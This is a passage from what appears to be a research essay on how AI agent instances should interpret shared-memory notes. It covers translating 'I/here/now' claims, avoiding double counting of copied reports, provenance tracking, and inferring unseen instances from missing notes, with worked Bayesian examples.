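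When one worker had read both numbers, required delegation flagged 34.2% of the conflicts, compared with 22.5% for a single agent on the same cases. When different workers had read them, it flagged 10.0%, compared with 18.9% for a single agent. These groups depend on what the agents happened to read, so they don't prove that splitting the evidence caused the difference. The required policy also assigned workers separate documents and kept the lead agent away from them, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of summarising.

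The workers reported to a lead agent rather than writing to a lasting store, but the same problem should arise whenever an instance must decide what to write down without knowing what its reader has seen. Complete transcripts avoid this problem but fill the reader's context. Optional delegation did best for all three models, which suggests a compromise in which agents write summaries but readers can still open the sources.

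### Translating "I", "here" and "now"

"I tested this just now" may be true of the instance that wrote it, but it is false of an instance that reads it a week later. Its truth depends on its centre, meaning who is speaking and when, and the note does not preserve that. A reader that copies the sentence into its own beliefs will think that it ran the test itself and that the result is recent.

Perception has a similar gap. In a blog post on integrating centred information, Schwarz points out that he can see that there is a red wall about a metre ahead, but he can't see who or when he is. This is normally harmless because the person who receives the information is also at its centre, whereas the reader of a note may be a different instance or may read it later.

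Schwarz, in *Experts with self-locating beliefs*, gives a rule for handling this. You are walking along a path, and a friend 2 km ahead phones to say, "There are strawberries here." If you trust your friend, you should conclude that there are strawberries 2 km ahead of you, not where you are. Let [+n]A mean that A is true n km further along the path, and [−n]A that it is true n km back. If your evidence E includes the fact that the expert is n km ahead, your credences should satisfy:

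P_you([+n]A, given that P_expert(A, given [−n]E) = x) = x

The rule translates in both directions. You apply the expert's claim to the expert's location. You may also know something the expert doesn't, so you want the credence the expert would have with your evidence, translated into the expert's terms. If you know that you are 1 km behind the expert, the expert should consider the possibility that you are 1 km behind, not that the expert is.

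Schwarz notes that a fully general rule would need to cover relations other than distance along a path. For a note, the relevant relation is between the reader now and the writer at the time of writing. The table applies the rule to three invented notes.

| The note | What a reader that trusts it should believe |
|---|---|
| "I tested the parser just now." | The instance that wrote the note tested the parser shortly before writing it. |
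| "The build here passes." | The build in the writer's workspace passed at the time of writing. |
| "The user prefers tabs." | The writer's user preferred tabs at the time of writing. |

The last note shows that a sentence can depend on its centre without containing "I", "here" or "now". *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) proposes a shared memory that separates reusable experience from the preferences of particular users. Mistaking whose information a note contains can be serious if the note concerns a password. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) studies how labelling an owner in an agent's memory affects the misuse of accounts across users.

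Sarah Moss's *Updating as Communication* (2012) uses communication to explain how one person's beliefs should change over time. You first form provisional credences from what you recall of your earlier self's beliefs, then adjust them for what you have learned since. Applied to the second note, the first step gives the reader the belief that the build passed when the writer checked it. The second step adjusts for new information, such as a later change to the code. Schwarz and Moss were not writing about software agents, so applying their accounts to notes is an inference. But the comparison between memory and communication is almost literal here, because an instance with no memory of earlier sessions has only the message to rely on.

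The instance may also have little idea how old the message is. When an instance is uncertain of its distance from the expert, Schwarz's rule is to work out what it should believe at each possible distance and average the results. Suppose the instance reads a note that a server is working, and thinks the note is equally likely to be an hour or a day old. If the chance that the server is still working is 95% after an hour and 60% after a day, the instance should be 77.5% confident that the server is working now.

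Schwarz's formula weights each possible distance by how likely you considered it before hearing from the expert. That is correct only if the message isn't evidence about the distance. A note that mentions a software version released this morning can't be a day old, so the reader should weight the note's possible ages by the credences it has after reading the note.

Schwarz says that if you know nothing about how your location relates to the expert's, you can learn from the expert's "strawberries here" only that there are strawberries somewhere. Likewise, a reader can learn from an unsigned, undated note about a test only that some instance ran the test at some time. The reader could be that instance, if it wrote the note earlier in a long session and the software has since removed that part of its context.

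*FluctlightDB* (2026) reports a failure that resembles the loss of a centre. The test used 50 cases, each with a verified fact and a conflicting claim from a chat, and asked the memory system for the verified value. When each case had its own store, the system's top result was right for all 50. When all the cases shared a store, it was right for nine (18%), because memories from different cases interfered with one another. A fact that was correct for one case could be the wrong answer to a similar question in another. The preprint offers no tested solution.

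### Two notes from one log

Even a correctly translated note can mislead a reader that doesn't know where its evidence came from. Suppose a service has failed and a new instance is 20% confident that the database is to blame. It then finds three notes:

- Instance A wrote, "I found signs of a database fault."
- Instance B wrote, "I found signs of a database fault."
- Instance C wrote, "I tested the database just now, and the test failed."

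A and B had read the same log file, while C's test was independent. The log entry is four times as likely if the database is to blame as if it isn't (80% against 20%). C's result is three times as likely if the database is to blame. The reader starts with odds of 1 to 4, so the log and the test should bring the odds to 1/4 × 4 × 3 = 3, or a credence of 75%.

| What the reader assumes | Odds that the database is to blame | Credence |
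|---|---|---|
| A and B read the same log, as the record of sources shows | 3 to 1 | 0.75 |
| All three notes are independent | 12 to 1 | 0.92 |
| A and B are as likely as not to have read the same log | 9 to 2 | 0.82 |
| All three notes repeat what is in the log | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |

Without a record of sources, the reader can't know that 0.75 is the right answer. If it assigns a 50% chance to A and B having used the same log, its best estimate is 0.82. The last row shows the opposite danger. A consolidation process that merged all three notes because they reach the same conclusion would discard C's test.

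The reader can make the same error with a note it wrote itself. Suppose the reader is A. It remembers its conclusion from the log and is 50% confident that the database is to blame, but it has lost the part of its context where it wrote the note. If it mistakes the note for another instance's independent finding, its confidence will rise to 80% without new evidence. A signature that A could recognise as its own would prevent this.

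*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) measured the effect of repeated reports in 300 test worlds. For each world, an aggregator combined up to 32 reports that all came from the same evidence and calculated a range that should have contained the right answer 95% of the time. When the aggregator assumed the reports were independent, its range contained the right answer 94% of the time with one report but only 26% with 32. When it tracked the reports' sources, the rate stayed between 85% and 94%.

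Language models don't always use information about sources when they have it. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested this with false claims about invented people, attributed to invented news outlets. Two locally run models accepted far more of the claims when the number of reports rose from one to three, and they ignored a note saying that the reports were reprints of the same story. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note. The experimenters supplied the information about sources, so the result doesn't show that Gemini could have discovered the copying itself.

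A note about sources can also cause mistakes. According to *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), telling a model how to count reports can make it give too little weight to evidence that isn't a copy. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed source changes how much weight models give to evidence, even if the claim is unconfirmed. Anyone who can edit a note could therefore make it more persuasive by naming a trusted source.

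It is safer for the store itself to record who wrote what. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested this on MemClaw, a commercial memory service. They created 50 chains of notes, each four levels deep, with later notes derived from earlier ones. The service traced every chain and identified the writers correctly. In the database example, A and B's session identifiers wouldn't be enough, because the reader also needs to know that both sessions opened the same log. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes source tracking in agents' memories as underdeveloped and recommends recording where each item came from, when an agent wrote it and whether it conflicts with newer evidence.

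### What missing notes show

An instance that finds three notes in a shared memory can't tell from the count alone how many instances ran before it. One instance may have written all three, and others may have written nothing. If the store reliably identifies the writers, the number of different writers is the minimum number of earlier instances. OpenAI's technical document states that an extraction can succeed without producing a memory, and Codex also leaves out old records that no session has used recently. A missing note is therefore weak evidence that an instance didn't run.

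The strength of the notes as evidence of how many instances ran depends on how often instances write. Suppose the reader finds exactly three notes, initially thinks it equally likely that three or ten instances ran, and knows that each instance independently leaves one note with probability w. If w is 0.3, the probability of exactly three notes is 0.027 with three instances and about 0.267 with ten, so the reader should be about 91% confident that ten ran. If w is 0.9, it should be almost certain that only three did. The reader can't determine w from the notes alone.

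This calculation assumes that the reader starts after all the writers have finished. If every instance reads the store before deciding whether to write, the reader also has to work out its place in the sequence. Suppose exactly three instances run one after another, and each leaves a note with probability 1/2. The first is certain to find the store empty, the second has a 1/2 chance of finding it empty, and the third has a 1/4 chance. An instance that finds no notes and began with equal credence in each position should have these credences:

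- first: 1 / (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) = 4/7
- second: 2/7
- third: 1/7

An empty store is therefore evidence that the instance is first, but not proof.

If a fair coin decides whether one instance or three will run, SIA and SSA again disagree about what an instance that finds the store empty should believe. With one instance, exactly one finds the store empty. With three, the expected number is 1.75. SIA therefore gives a credence of 1.75/2.75, or about 0.64, that the operator planned three instances. SSA, with all the instances in the reference class, uses the expected fraction that find the store empty, which is 1 for one instance and 1.75/3 for three, and gives a credence of about 0.37. As with the provider's quiet and busy days, an instance can use 0.64 if it knows that the operator runs both kinds of job equally often.

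Missing notes can also mislead an instance that reads the store. Suppose instances write only when a tool fails, and the store contains three reports of failure. The tool failed every time if three instances used it once each, but only 10% of the time if 30 did. Codex's documentation lists "known pitfalls" among the things worth remembering, so an instance reading such a memory might expect it to contain more failures than successes. To estimate the failure rate, the instance needs to know how many instances used the tool without writing anything.

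Sometimes the store rejects an instance's note. Margalit and colleagues found that MemClaw's filter for near-duplicates, which ran before its check for contradictions, could block a note that contradicted an existing one. Two notes about whether a server is working can differ by one word and contradict each other. A lack of conflicting notes in the store is therefore not good evidence that the instances agreed.

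A reader who wants to know how many instances ran needs records that don't depend on what the instances chose to write. Anthropic's platform logs an agent's reads of a store as well as its writes, so a developer can find a session that read the notes and added nothing. Such records matter most after temporary agents have shut down. In Arbel and colleagues' story about the home network, some agents shut down months before the investigation, and nobody claims the agent that authorised a crucial step.
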